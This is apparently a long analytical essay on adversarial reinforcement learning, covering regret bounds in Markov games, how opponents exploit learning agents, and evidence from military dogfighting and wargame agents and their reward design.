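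*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that when transitions can change too, the agent may face something like a combination lock. It makes H choices between two actions, and a fixed secret code determines which action is right in each state. In every episode the opponent rearranges the transitions at random, so the states along the way give no clue to the code. The agent receives a high reward only if all its choices are right. It can do little better than try the 2ᴴ combinations one by one, and with 20 choices there are about a million.

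The agent in this example cannot see its opponent's actions, but seeing them would not guarantee low regret. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that regret can still be exponential in H if the opponent picks at random from just H fixed policies. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, the agent can achieve regret of order √T, measured against the best policy that depends only on the current state. The revealed policy includes what the opponent would have done in situations that never arose, which a record of its actions leaves out. Even then, finding a low-regret policy can take an impractical amount of computation.

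In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) let the opponent use different transitions in every episode, all chosen in advance. Total regret is of order √((SA)ᴴT), so regret per episode still falls towards zero, but no algorithm can improve on this total by more than logarithmic factors. The best policy may need memory, because early events in an episode can reveal which transitions the opponent has chosen. In one small example, the best memoryless policy has an average loss of 0.4, while a policy with memory has none.

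The exponent H makes this guarantee almost useless for long episodes. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret per episode falls to 1 only after about 10¹³ episodes. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) shows that the exponent depends only on the number of steps the opponent can tamper with. If the opponent can change one known step out of ten, the same calculation gives 40,000 episodes. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) instead adds the total amount of tampering to the usual √T bound. An opponent who makes a large change in every episode still causes regret proportional to T.

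An agent can also aim for a lower benchmark, such as the game's minimax value. Tian and colleagues' algorithm approaches this value in an unknown game, with regret of order T^(2/3), even if it never sees the opponent's actions. It isn't guaranteed to exploit a weak opponent.

Policy regret is harder to control in games with many steps. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that it can remain hard to control even if the opponent has a short memory and responds by a fixed rule. If the opponent's responses to similar policies can be unrelated, the agent may have to try every policy. They obtain regret of order √T by assuming that similar policies provoke similar responses. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to games with hidden information, if the opponent's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy.

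Many opponents may behave like this, but one who always plays a best response does not. In the convoy game, a best-responding ambusher waits in the south if the convoy goes north 37% of the time, but in the north if the convoy goes north 38% of the time. In a zero-sum game, the agent can still guarantee itself the minimax value against such an opponent. The remaining difficulty is an opponent who deliberately trains the agent to respond in a certain way.

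### How to exploit a learner

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much one player (the optimiser) can gain from knowing that its opponent (the learner) uses a low-regret algorithm. Over many rounds, the optimiser can always get almost the Stackelberg value per round, which is the most it could get by committing to a policy first. It can sometimes get more if the learner nearly always plays the action with the highest total reward so far, as multiplicative weights and Exp3 do.

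The following game is a slightly simplified version of their example. The optimiser chooses the row, and its payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner does best with Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If the optimiser plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average, whichever column the learner chooses.

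Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, whose total rises to 50, while the total for Middle falls to −500. Left loses its lead 50 rounds after the optimiser switches. The learner then moves to Right, whose total is 0, because Middle is still far behind. It stays there for the remaining 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns 900.

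The learner has no external regret, because it earned 0 overall and no single action played in every round would have earned more. Swap regret measures how much a learner would have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. Here it is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser facing a learner with low swap regret cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The same is true of any low-regret learner that has only two actions or plays a zero-sum game. The convoy meets both conditions, so over enough trips with similar cargoes, an ambusher cannot keep its average much below 3.75 per trip.

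Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as a state that the optimiser steers, but they leave open how to compute the best way to steer it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that this computation is hard, using the Independent Set problem from graph theory. That gives learners little protection in practice, since an opponent can profit without finding the best manipulation, and the manipulation described above has only two phases.

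Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on another agent's learning. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and others published in 2018, maximises

J₁(π₁, π₂ + Δπ₂(π₁)),

where Δπ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, which depends on the agent's own policy. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate as long as the other did.

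Shaping can also be hostile. The villagers shape the convoy by closing the road after each refusal. If they raise the toll from 2 to 9, always paying earns the convoy 1 per trip and always refusing earns nothing. A convoy that learns in blocks therefore learns to pay, giving up nine-tenths of its cargo's value, while one that minimises external regret refuses and leaves the villagers with almost no income. Low policy regret makes an agent easier to extort, even though it helps the agent respond to incentives.

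*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that resists the other player's attempts to explore its behaviour, accepting a limited amount of regret to do so. The opponent then has to work out whether the learner's responses are genuine.

### A feint against the convoy

The long-run guarantees assume many rounds with similar stakes. An ambusher who knows when a valuable cargo will travel can exploit this. For 20 days he waits in the south, and a convoy that has learned to go north earns 200. On day 21 the cargo is worth 50 times as much, so a safe trip earns 500 in the north or 300 in the south. The ambusher moves to the north, and the convoy loses the cargo.

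| Convoy's rule | Days 1–20 | Day 21 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep learning | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Safe mixture every day | 75 | 187.5 | 262.5 |
| Learn, but use the safe mixture on day 21 | 200 | 187.5 | 387.5 |

The safe mixture goes north with probability 0.375 and earns an average of only 3.75 per day during the first 20 days. On day 21 it takes the south road with probability 0.625, which earns it 187.5 on average.

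By waiting in the south for 20 days as a feint, the ambusher lets the learner earn 125 more than the safe mixture would have. If the last cargo is worth M times the usual amount, the safe mixture earns 3.75M on day 21, so the learner ends up worse off only if M exceeds 125/3.75, or about 33. If M is smaller, the convoy does better to keep learning, even though the ambusher is deceiving it.

Multiplicative weights would not have prevented the loss. With the learning rate from the proof and 21 days in total, the convoy would have a chance of about 0.003% of choosing the south road on day 21. Its regret would be well within the guarantee. The bound is proportional to the largest possible reward, which is now 500. Over 21 days the bound is about 1,350, while the best fixed road would have earned only 300.

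If the ambusher repeated the same 21-day cycle, the bound would eventually become useful. Always going south would earn 300 per cycle, compared with 262.5 for the safe mixture, and a low-regret learner's average would approach 300. But the bound only guarantees that the learner will overtake the safe mixture within about 1,300 cycles, or 74 years. It might do so much sooner, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

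### When to keep learning and when to fix the policy

Learning suits a convoy that makes many similar trips. Each mistake does little harm, and the bound on regret per trip soon becomes small compared with what the convoy can gain from an ambusher's habits. For a rare, valuable cargo, the convoy should switch to the safe mixture, as in the last row of the table. To do this, it only needs to know before departure that the cargo is unusual. An ambusher who expects the switch can still surprise the convoy on other trips, but he then captures only ordinary cargo.

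This advice depends on having a safe policy. In the convoy game, the minimax policy is easy to calculate, and an opponent who studies it learns nothing useful. Nobody can calculate a minimax policy for a game as large as Go, and a network that has stopped learning may have a flaw that an opponent can exploit in nearly every game. For such an agent, keeping the same policy indefinitely is riskier than updating it.

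The agent can update its policy between engagements instead of during them. The block method works this way. Arora's algorithm also keeps one policy for each period, but ends a period early if the data contradict its model of the opponent. Keeping the policy fixed for a while shows how the opponent responds to it. It also gives developers time to train a challenger against each new version before deploying that version, and to check whether a recent change in the opponent's behaviour looks like bait. An agent that updates after every move cannot make that check.

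The opponent can study the policy during the same period, so the right interval between updates depends on how quickly he can find a weakness and how much he can gain from it before the next one. If he needs only one success, as on day 21, an update afterwards comes too late.

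## What have military agents trained by reinforcement learning shown?

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that the most common task in this research is fighting other aircraft, particularly in close-range dogfights. Since 2020, agents trained by reinforcement learning have beaten expert pilots in simulated dogfights, and AI agents have flown real fighters. But most of the opponents followed fixed rules, cooperated with the test or met the agent only a few times. An enemy in a war could have months to study an agent and a strong reason to do so.

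### AlphaDogfight

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI could fly an F-16 in simulated close-range combat. Eight teams took part. At the 2020 final, the winning agent, from Heron Systems, also beat an expert human pilot. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how they trained the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN. PHANG-MAN won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors.

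The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of its opponent. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. It won if the opponent ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

PHANG-MAN consisted of four policies. Three could fly the aircraft, choosing stick, rudder and throttle settings 50 times a second. One manoeuvred for a controlling position behind the opponent, while the other two attacked from any direction and differed in how much risk they took. The fourth chose, ten times a second, which of the three should fly. All four maximised a discounted sum of rewards for aiming well, with penalties for letting the opponent aim well and for flying too low.

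With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away kept only 0.66% of its weight. It kept 37% for the policy that chose among the others. The agent was therefore optimising mainly for the next few seconds, and needed rewards for good positions as a substitute for a victory that might be minutes away.

Pope and colleagues trained PHANG-MAN against copies of itself and 30 different opponents, some of which imitated other teams' agents. It fought more often against the opponents that gave it trouble. Before the final, they tested each version in 300 fights against an earlier version and two of its own component policies. The version they entered won 191 of its fights, lost 57 and drew the rest.

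The 5–0 result against the instructor is impressive, but it is compatible with a true win rate of only 55%. The instructor could change tactics between fights, but had only five fights to find something that worked.

### The X-62A

AlphaDogfight prepared for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 test aircraft. The agents first fought simulated adversaries, and in 2023 they moved on to dogfights with a human-piloted aircraft. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 the X-62A carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet.

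These flights showed that software could control a real fighter in close combat manoeuvres, but the agent had help that it would not have in a war. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), an Air Force test pilot's account, explains that the opponent's aircraft supplied the necessary data, so the agent did not have to find its opponent with sensors. Search also says that the X-62A tests lacked uncooperative adversaries and contested conditions.

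Some agents in the programme may not have been trained by reinforcement learning. For example, a team from the Air Force and MIT flew a "liquid time-constant network". The name describes the neural network's structure, not how it was trained, and researchers have also trained such networks to imitate experts.

### The flights of 2026

In April 2026 the X-62A intercepted a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, and the Air Force announced the results in August. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked the T-38 and passed the data to the agent. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information, so these flights partly answer Search's criticism about sensors. Ryan does not say whether the T-38 tried to escape or deceive the agent, or how the agent was trained.

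DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 from the standard fleet, whereas the X-62A is one of a kind. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The modified F-16s will take part in a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements. Despite the name, DARPA's release does not mention reinforcement learning or describe any opponent or combat result.

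On 26 October, two uncrewed FQ-44A aircraft flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres over Nevada. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) reports in *FQ-44A Fury* that Shield AI's Hivemind software controlled both. Hivemind is a product name and does not indicate how the agents learned.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown its own agents on the Gripen E, an operational fighter, in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios. According to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, published in November, the agents accumulated millions of simulated flight hours and learned by having their actions continuously evaluated against set objectives. This sounds like reinforcement learning, but Halldale says only that Saab used "various AI techniques". The article gives no win rate and does not describe the opponents.

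It is plausible that the Gripen agents were trained by reinforcement learning, but this is unconfirmed for them and for the other three systems. The flights are good evidence of progress in controlling aircraft, using live sensors and coordinating, but poor evidence of how well an agent trained by reinforcement learning would do against an enemy who responds to it.

Mock dogfights between AI-controlled fighters have become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA's next goal is combat beyond visual range. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports a plan to move from single-aircraft flights to group flights over the following 12 to 24 months. Combat beyond visual range is harder strategically as well as technically, because each side has to infer the other's position and intentions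 from incomplete data. Each side also has more opportunity to hide or bluff than in a dogfight, where both can usually see each other.

### Beyond visual range in simulation

A Brazilian project shows in more detail how such an agent might learn. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, simulated engagements between two pairs of F-16s that started 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. The learned policy controlled the leader of the blue pair in one version and both blue aircraft in the other. The red pair followed rules written by experts and did not adapt.

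The main reward compares the directions in which opposing aircraft point. For each red and blue pair, it takes the angle by which red's nose points away from blue, subtracts the angle by which blue's nose points away from red, and divides the result by 180 degrees. If red is pointing 100 degrees away and blue only 10, the score is 0.5. The agent receives the average over all pairs, plus a bonus for having both a better angle and a speed advantage over the nearest opponent.

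The policy-gradient method PPO earned the most reward of four standard algorithms, and its engagements were among the shortest. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. The agents learned to cooperate through a reward for the whole team, without being programmed to do so.

Dantas and colleagues interpret short engagements with high rewards as decisive ones. However, an engagement ended when any aircraft was destroyed, including a blue one, and the reward did not count kills or losses. They do not report how often the agents won. The simulated aircraft stayed at a constant altitude. They warn that the policy may overfit to a predictable adversary if its opponents do not adapt, and they list self-play against adaptive opponents as future work.

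### A red team for wargames

In military exercises, the red team plays the enemy and the blue team plays the friendly side. In *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, a US Naval Postgraduate School study for Marine Corps Systems Command, Ballard (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a red team against a blue team with a fixed strategy. Ballard then changed the blue team's behaviour to see whether red could still win.

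The experiment used hexagonal maps 10 or 15 cells wide, with two or five company-sized units on each side. First, a blue team learned to defeat a red team that stood still. Ballard then froze the blue policy and trained a red team to beat it. In the third stage, each blue unit moved at random 25% or 75% of the time and otherwise followed its old policy. The two sides fought 100 battles, and red had to eliminate every blue unit to win a battle.

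Ballard repeated this 304 times with different settings and three policy-gradient algorithms: PPO, a basic version called vanilla policy gradient (VPG), and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which strictly limits how far each update can change the policy.

| Algorithm | Training runs | Red's average win rate | Runs in which red never won |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPG | 92 | 22.3% | 64 |
| PPO | 92 | 30.0% | 57 |
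| TRPO | 120 | 41.2% | 59 |

Only the difference between TRPO and VPG was statistically significant. Across all runs, red won 32% of battles on average, and in 180 of the 304 runs it won none of its 100 battles. Ballard interprets the battles in those 180 runs as ones that neither side won, but the win rate counts only red's victories, so blue may have won some of them.

Ballard found that red's win rate was about the same whether blue moved randomly 25% or 75% of the time, and concludes that the red team was fairly resistant to changes in blue's strategy. The conclusion is too strong, because random moves are not a response to red's tactics. Retraining blue against the new red team would have been a much better test. Ballard also does not report how often red beat the unchanged blue team, so we can't tell how much of its advantage red lost when blue's behaviour changed.

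PPO was a possible exception, since more random blue moves greatly reduced its win rate in a statistical model. This result may be an artefact, because the model estimated 46 coefficients from 92 runs and gave a negative baseline win rate, which is impossible. The simple correlation between random moves and PPO's win rate was only 0.04.

The number of blue units affected red's win rate far more than how randomly they moved, and red won much less often against five units than against two. Ballard describes the trained red team as highly sensitive to changes in the environment, but map and team sizes stayed the same through all three stages of each run. The experiment therefore shows which conditions suited red but doesn't test how a red team trained in one environment would perform in another.

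### AGAMOTTO

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning tool of the same name from the US Army Cyber Institute for leaders of small units. The tool copies a planned mission from the Army's mapping software into a combat simulator, where it can replay the leader's plan or use reinforcement learning to look for a better one. Leaders at this level often have only hours to plan, so Corbett set a limit of six hours on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

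In the first tests, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village at a training centre in California. The agent observed only its own coordinates and those of the objective. It received a reward of 5 for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed. It lost 5 if its own squad was destroyed and 0.5 for each of its soldiers killed. It also received 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and lost 0.0008 for each that took it farther away.

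Corbett trained the agent with the original settings and with four variations. The curiosity bonus in the table is an extra reward for exploring.

| Training variant | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Own losses per episode | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 7.75 | 0 | 0 | 229 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0 | 0 | 155 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 | 209 |
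| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 212 |
| No rewards for individual deaths | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 | 211 |

All five runs finished within six hours, but none produced a usable plan for destroying the enemy. The variant with the highest reward killed nobody. Corbett suggests that the agent settled too early on a locally optimal route.

In the run without a curiosity bonus, the agent was apparently earning rewards by approaching the enemy without fighting. There were no kills, so the only positive reward left was the 0.002 for moving closer. To average 8.20, the squad must have collected it about 4,100 times per episode, and an episode lasted at most 5,000 steps. The only variant with any kills had no rewards for individual deaths, but Corbett does not report repeated runs, so this may be chance.

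Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough for planning at this speed, and proposes starting from the leader's own plan. This still untested approach might solve the exploration problem, but the resulting plan would still depend on where the leader expects the enemy to be. Corbett does not describe an enemy that learns, and a route that works well against an enemy in the expected position may fail if the enemy moves.

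### The gap between simulator and reality

Real combat is too rare and dangerous to provide much training data, so all these agents learn mostly or entirely in simulators. They then perform worse in the real world, a loss engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

When Pope and colleagues ran PHANG-MAN on a different type of graphics processor, the same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth, which is a smaller error than any simulator makes in reproducing a real aircraft. The agent acted 50 times a second, and these differences sometimes accumulated enough to turn a win into a loss or a loss into a win. The researchers responded by cutting off the later decimal places of the inputs and actions.

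Real flight can also lead to situations that never occurred in training. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor aircraft whose first real flights went badly. The failures could have come from the learned controller or from the system that located the target. To test the controller alone, the researchers gave it a virtual target with known coordinates, and it flew much as it had in simulation.

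But each simulated engagement had ended when the interceptor reached its target, so training gave the controller no experience of what to do afterwards. In real flight, the aircraft flew through the virtual target and kept going, and in three of six engagements with a stationary target it then made an aggressive manoeuvre to find the target again.

Changing the agent's own aircraft creates a similar problem. In *BVR Sim*, Sun (2026) trained a policy on a simulated F-16 and moved it to four other aircraft without retraining. The policy won an average of 45.5% of engagements, even though Sun had adapted the low-level flight controls to each aircraft.

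An engineer would normally correct the most common and most harmful errors first. This is sensible when the agent's mistakes don't affect how often each situation occurs, as with gusts of wind. But an enemy who finds out that the agent handles a situation badly can try to create that situation more often.

Suppose an agent wins 90% of engagements under conditions that the simulator got right and 20% under conditions that it got wrong. If the conditions it got wrong arise in 2% of engagements, the agent wins 88.6% of the time, and ordinary test flights might not reveal a problem. If an enemy can bring about those conditions in 80% of engagements, the agent wins only 34%. The same calculation applies to the rings that defeat the Go program KataGo.

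Sensors offer many such opportunities. Search notes that infrared sensors can lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky, that radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and that warning receivers can report threats that don't exist. Without satellite navigation, an aircraft's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. These faults are occasional in a peacetime test, but an enemy could cause some of them deliberately, by choosing an approach that makes its aircraft hard to see or by jamming satellite signals before an attack.

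The enemy may deliberately cause some of the errors, and more accurate aerodynamics would not correct those. A combat simulator needs a model of the enemy's missiles, jammers and tactics, which the enemy keeps secret and can change. The enemy can also behave misleadingly in exercises and minor incidents, as the ambusher did for 20 days before the valuable cargo arrived.

One common remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's physics, sensors and other settings during training. Pope and colleagues planned to add it. It makes an agent less dependent on any one setting, but the agent still maximises its average reward over the variations the developers thought of, weighted by how often they included each one. Training with a robust objective would instead prepare the agent for the worst of these variations, but would make it more cautious.

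The enemy's task is difficult too. An attacker on KataGo could play the program millions of times, while an air force might observe only a few engagements and could lose an aircraft in each. Combat is also unpredictable, so a trick that depends on precise timing may not work twice. But PHANG-MAN's simulator used JSBSim, an open-source model of aircraft flight, and so does Sun's. An enemy who knew that an agent had trained on such a model could compare the model with data from real aircraft. Large defence companies also have their own simulators, which would be harder to study.

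### Has anyone trained an attacker?

None of these studies and announcements reports the exploitability of a military agent or the results of training an attacker against the finished agent. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, and the recent announcements are too brief to rule that out.

Ballard's study comes closest to measuring exploitability. Its red team learned to beat one frozen blue policy, which is how adversarial policies are trained. Ballard does not report red's win rate against that policy, which would have given a lower bound on blue's exploitability. A high rate would not have been surprising, since the blue team had trained only against an enemy that stood still.

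PHANG-MAN's most relevant result is its loss to Heron's agent in the final. They played 20 rounds from neutral starting positions, so the loss is evidence that PHANG-MAN was exploitable. However, Heron's agent had to do well against many opponents, and an attacker that only had to beat PHANG-MAN might have done better. Pope and colleagues used old versions and components of the agent in their own tests, which helps to check progress but is a poor way to find weaknesses that all of them share.

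A developer who already has the agent and its simulator could afford to train an attacker specifically to beat it. PHANG-MAN's flying policies took up to a month to train and the policy that chose among them up to a week, each on a single large rented computer. Training an attacker might take a similar amount of computing and no flight time, but any success would need checking in flight because the attacker might have exploited an error in the simulator. If it failed, the developer would know only that this attacker had found no weakness, but that would still be more informative than another set of wins against scripted opponents.

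### The developers' case

Developers can answer that no one plans to send an unsupervised, unchanging agent to war. They rely on human supervision, varied training opponents and frequent retraining, and some evidence supports each.

Safeguards limit the harm an agent's bad decision can do, whatever caused it. DARPA's F-16s carry a pilot who can take control with a switch. During the X-62A's April flights, engineers tested rules intended to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. In the Brazilian simulation, the learned policy controls only the engagement, while fixed rules handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base.

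A supervisor might also notice a trick that the agent misses. KataGo lost games that a person with a few months' experience could have saved, so an agent's worst blunders may be obvious to a human. But the supervisor is unlikely to see the problem in time when an agent changes its controls 50 times a second in a dogfight. Seeing it in time is more realistic at long range, where Dantas and colleagues' agents keep each heading for about five seconds. DARPA eventually wants human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, which would leave them less attention for each aircraft.

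Training against varied opponents also helps. One of PHANG-MAN's training opponents caused it to hit the minimum altitude too often, and Pope and colleagues learned from this that they needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics. A single opponent might never have revealed this. But variety protects an agent only if the opponents cover the kinds of attack an enemy will find. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to a new attacker after nine rounds of training against earlier ones, and the military studies have not attempted anything comparable.

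The developers' best argument may be that retraining can change an agent's behaviour enough to stop an old trick from working, as happened when KataGo's updated networks beat the original attacker. The Go researchers could download each new network and adapt their attacker to it, but an enemy without a copy of the new agent would have to risk aircraft to find out whether the trick still worked.

Slow retraining is a limitation. DARPA says its F-16s allow rapid development because the AI equipment leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. The Air Force and MIT team needed six months to get its network into the air, which Search describes as fast, and the ground tests for the April flights took up to three months. Computing a new policy may take only weeks, but developers still have to check that it is safe to fly. They also need to know why the old policy lost, and an aircraft that has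 been shot down may not return the data they need to find out.

An agent can be useful even if opponents can exploit it. Human pilots have predictable habits too, and an agent compares well with them if it makes fewer mistakes overall. But aircraft running the same software all have the same weaknesses, whereas pilots differ from one another. An enemy who discovers a weakness in the software can use it against the whole fleet until the next update.

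## What should count as reward in a war?

Retraining can correct a weakness in how an agent flies or fights, but not a mistake about what it should be trying to achieve. War has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who has won, so developers of combat agents have to decide what earns reward.

### Proxies for victory

Most developers reward things that a simulator can count and that usually accompany success. In air combat these are mainly positions. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) combines three terms: 1,000 points for a victory or −1,000 for a defeat at the end, a score at every step for pointing at the enemy from a suitable distance, and a penalty while a missile is approaching. Their weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but these are a poor guide to what matters most to the agent, because a small reward at every step can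 add up to more than a large one at the end. Sun's simulator offers more terms, including altitude, speed, survival and missile evasion, and developers can switch off any of them by setting its weight to zero.

Ground combat simulations tend to base reward on territory and losses. In TigerClaw, a US Army scenario built in StarCraft II, a Blue armoured force has to cross a dry riverbed and defeat a Red force on the other side. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes how TigerClaw's designers replaced the game's own score. In the version used in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2024), Blue gains 10 points for each unit that crosses and loses 10 for each that retreats. It also gains 10 for each Red unit destroyed and loses 10 for each unit it loses. A second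 scenario drops the points for crossing, to encourage Blue to defend. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) describes separate wargame policies trained to occupy cities, preserve their own units or destroy the enemy's.

Small changes in a proxy can produce different tactics. For PHANG-MAN's two attacking policies, Pope and colleagues replaced the reward for getting behind the opponent with one that depended only on where the agent's own nose was pointing, so these policies would even attack head-on. Designers also have to close loopholes. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) rewards a dogfight kill only if a missile hits, so ramming the opponent earns nothing.

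### How a helpful bonus made agents worse at escaping

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards for the same task. In a two-dimensional simulator, pairs of aircraft learned to escape from scripted opponents. The basic reward consisted only of penalties: 2 points for being shot down, 2 for shooting down a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the area.

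The researchers then added rewards for keeping away from opponents. One version gave the agent 0.1 points for each step it spent more than 13 km from its opponents, and took away 0.1 when it was within 6 km. Another gave the bonus only if the agent was also flying faster than 600 knots. With both versions, the agents survived for slightly less time in training and lost more often in evaluation, especially with the speed bonus, which made them fly out of the area more often.

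The paper's explanation is that the bonuses could outweigh the penalties. The bonuses from 20 steps at a safe distance cancel the penalty for being shot down, and those from 50 steps cancel the penalty for leaving the area, while an episode can last 300 steps. Discounting probably made this worse. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a 5-point penalty 50 steps away counts for 0.38 points now, less than the bonuses from the next five steps.

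The same study changed the reward for fighting by adding an extra penalty for the victim of friendly fire. This reduced such incidents, but the agents became more cautious and more fights ended in a draw. The paper concludes that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and keeps the original reward. That conclusion is reasonable for winning simulated fights, but in a real air force, whoever sets the size of the penalty also decides how many of its own pilots to risk for a higher win rate, whether or not they have considered the question.

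### Offering bait

An enemy who knows the proxy can let the agent score points while it loses something more valuable. Suppose Red leaves a crossing open in TigerClaw and prepares an ambush behind it. Blue earns 100 points by sending ten units across and another 30 by destroying three Red units. Red then destroys all ten Blue units, and Blue loses 100 points. Blue finishes with 30 points and no units left. It would have scored 0 by staying where it was, so an agent that maximises this reward prefers the ambush.

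Training against an opponent that learns may not solve this problem. If Red's reward in training is the negative of Blue's, Red learns to deny Blue points, for example by guarding the crossings. A real enemy does not care about Blue's points and will give them away if that helps it win. A minimax policy has zero exploitability in the simulated game and guarantees Blue a certain average score there, but it could still be easy to exploit in the battle that the score was meant to represent.

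### When extra rewards leave the game unchanged

Potential-based shaping, which Straka and Schmid used in Generals.io, avoids this because whenever the potential φ falls, the agent loses the points it gained when φ rose. In TigerClaw, without discounting, φ could be 10 points for each Blue unit across the riverbed. Blue would gain 10 when a unit crossed and lose 10 when one retreated, as it does now. It would also lose 10 for each unit destroyed on the far side and 10 for each unit still there at the end, so the points for crossing would always add up to zero. The ambush would then be worth −70, and Blue would do better to stay where it was.

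TigerClaw's reward leaves out these deductions, so it changes which policy is best. The designers may have intended this, since they wanted to encourage an attack, but it makes the points for crossing part of the goal and not merely a training aid. The bonus for keeping away from opponents is not potential-based either, since an aircraft that stays 13 km away keeps earning it. A potential-based bonus would reward the aircraft only for reaching that distance, and with γ below 1 it would penalise staying there. If φ is 10 and γ is 0.99, the penalty is 0.1 per step.

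Andrew Ng and others proved in 1999 that such shaping never changes the best policies of an MDP. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves the same for the Nash equilibria of general-sum Markov games, provided that every player's extra reward has this form. Any other kind of extra reward can change the best policies or equilibria in some game, although it may be harmless in a particular one.

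Garrido-Merchán warns that shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players learn. This matters little in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value, but it can matter a lot in a war.

### Both sides can lose

The battle simulator *TABX* (2026) counts a tie as a loss, because agents that are penalised for losing often learn to avoid combat. This rule makes sense in a game, and its creators stress that the simulator does not represent real military operations. But in a real confrontation, avoiding combat may be the best outcome for everyone.

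In a zero-sum model, a ceasefire could never benefit both sides, and escalation could never leave both worse off. Deterrence would make no sense either, since it relies on threats that would harm both sides if carried out.

Some military problems are close to zero-sum. *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* (McCarthy, Dahan and White, 2024) models a campaign in which two sides fight over objectives such as airports, a capital city or control of the air. Each side tries to hold as many as possible, weighted by importance. Only one side can hold an airport at a time, so a zero-sum model suits the question of which side will control each objective. But it leaves out the losses and damage the fighting causes, so capturing the capital intact is worth the same as capturing it in ruins.

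The stag hunt, a standard game about trust, can represent two states, A and B, in a crisis. Each can hold back or strike first. The payoffs are Garrido-Merchán's, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A strikes | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Subtracting 4 from every number would turn them into losses compared with peace, without changing either side's choices. Mutual restraint is best for both sides and is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual strikes are also an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to strike. A does better to hold back only if the probability that B holds back is above two-thirds.

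Every obvious way of making this game zero-sum favours striking. If A assumes that B only wants to hurt it, striking guarantees it 3, compared with 1 for holding back. If A's reward is its own payoff minus B's, striking is worth 2 more than holding back, whatever B does. If A's reward is the negative of B's payoff, striking is better when B holds back and no worse when B strikes.

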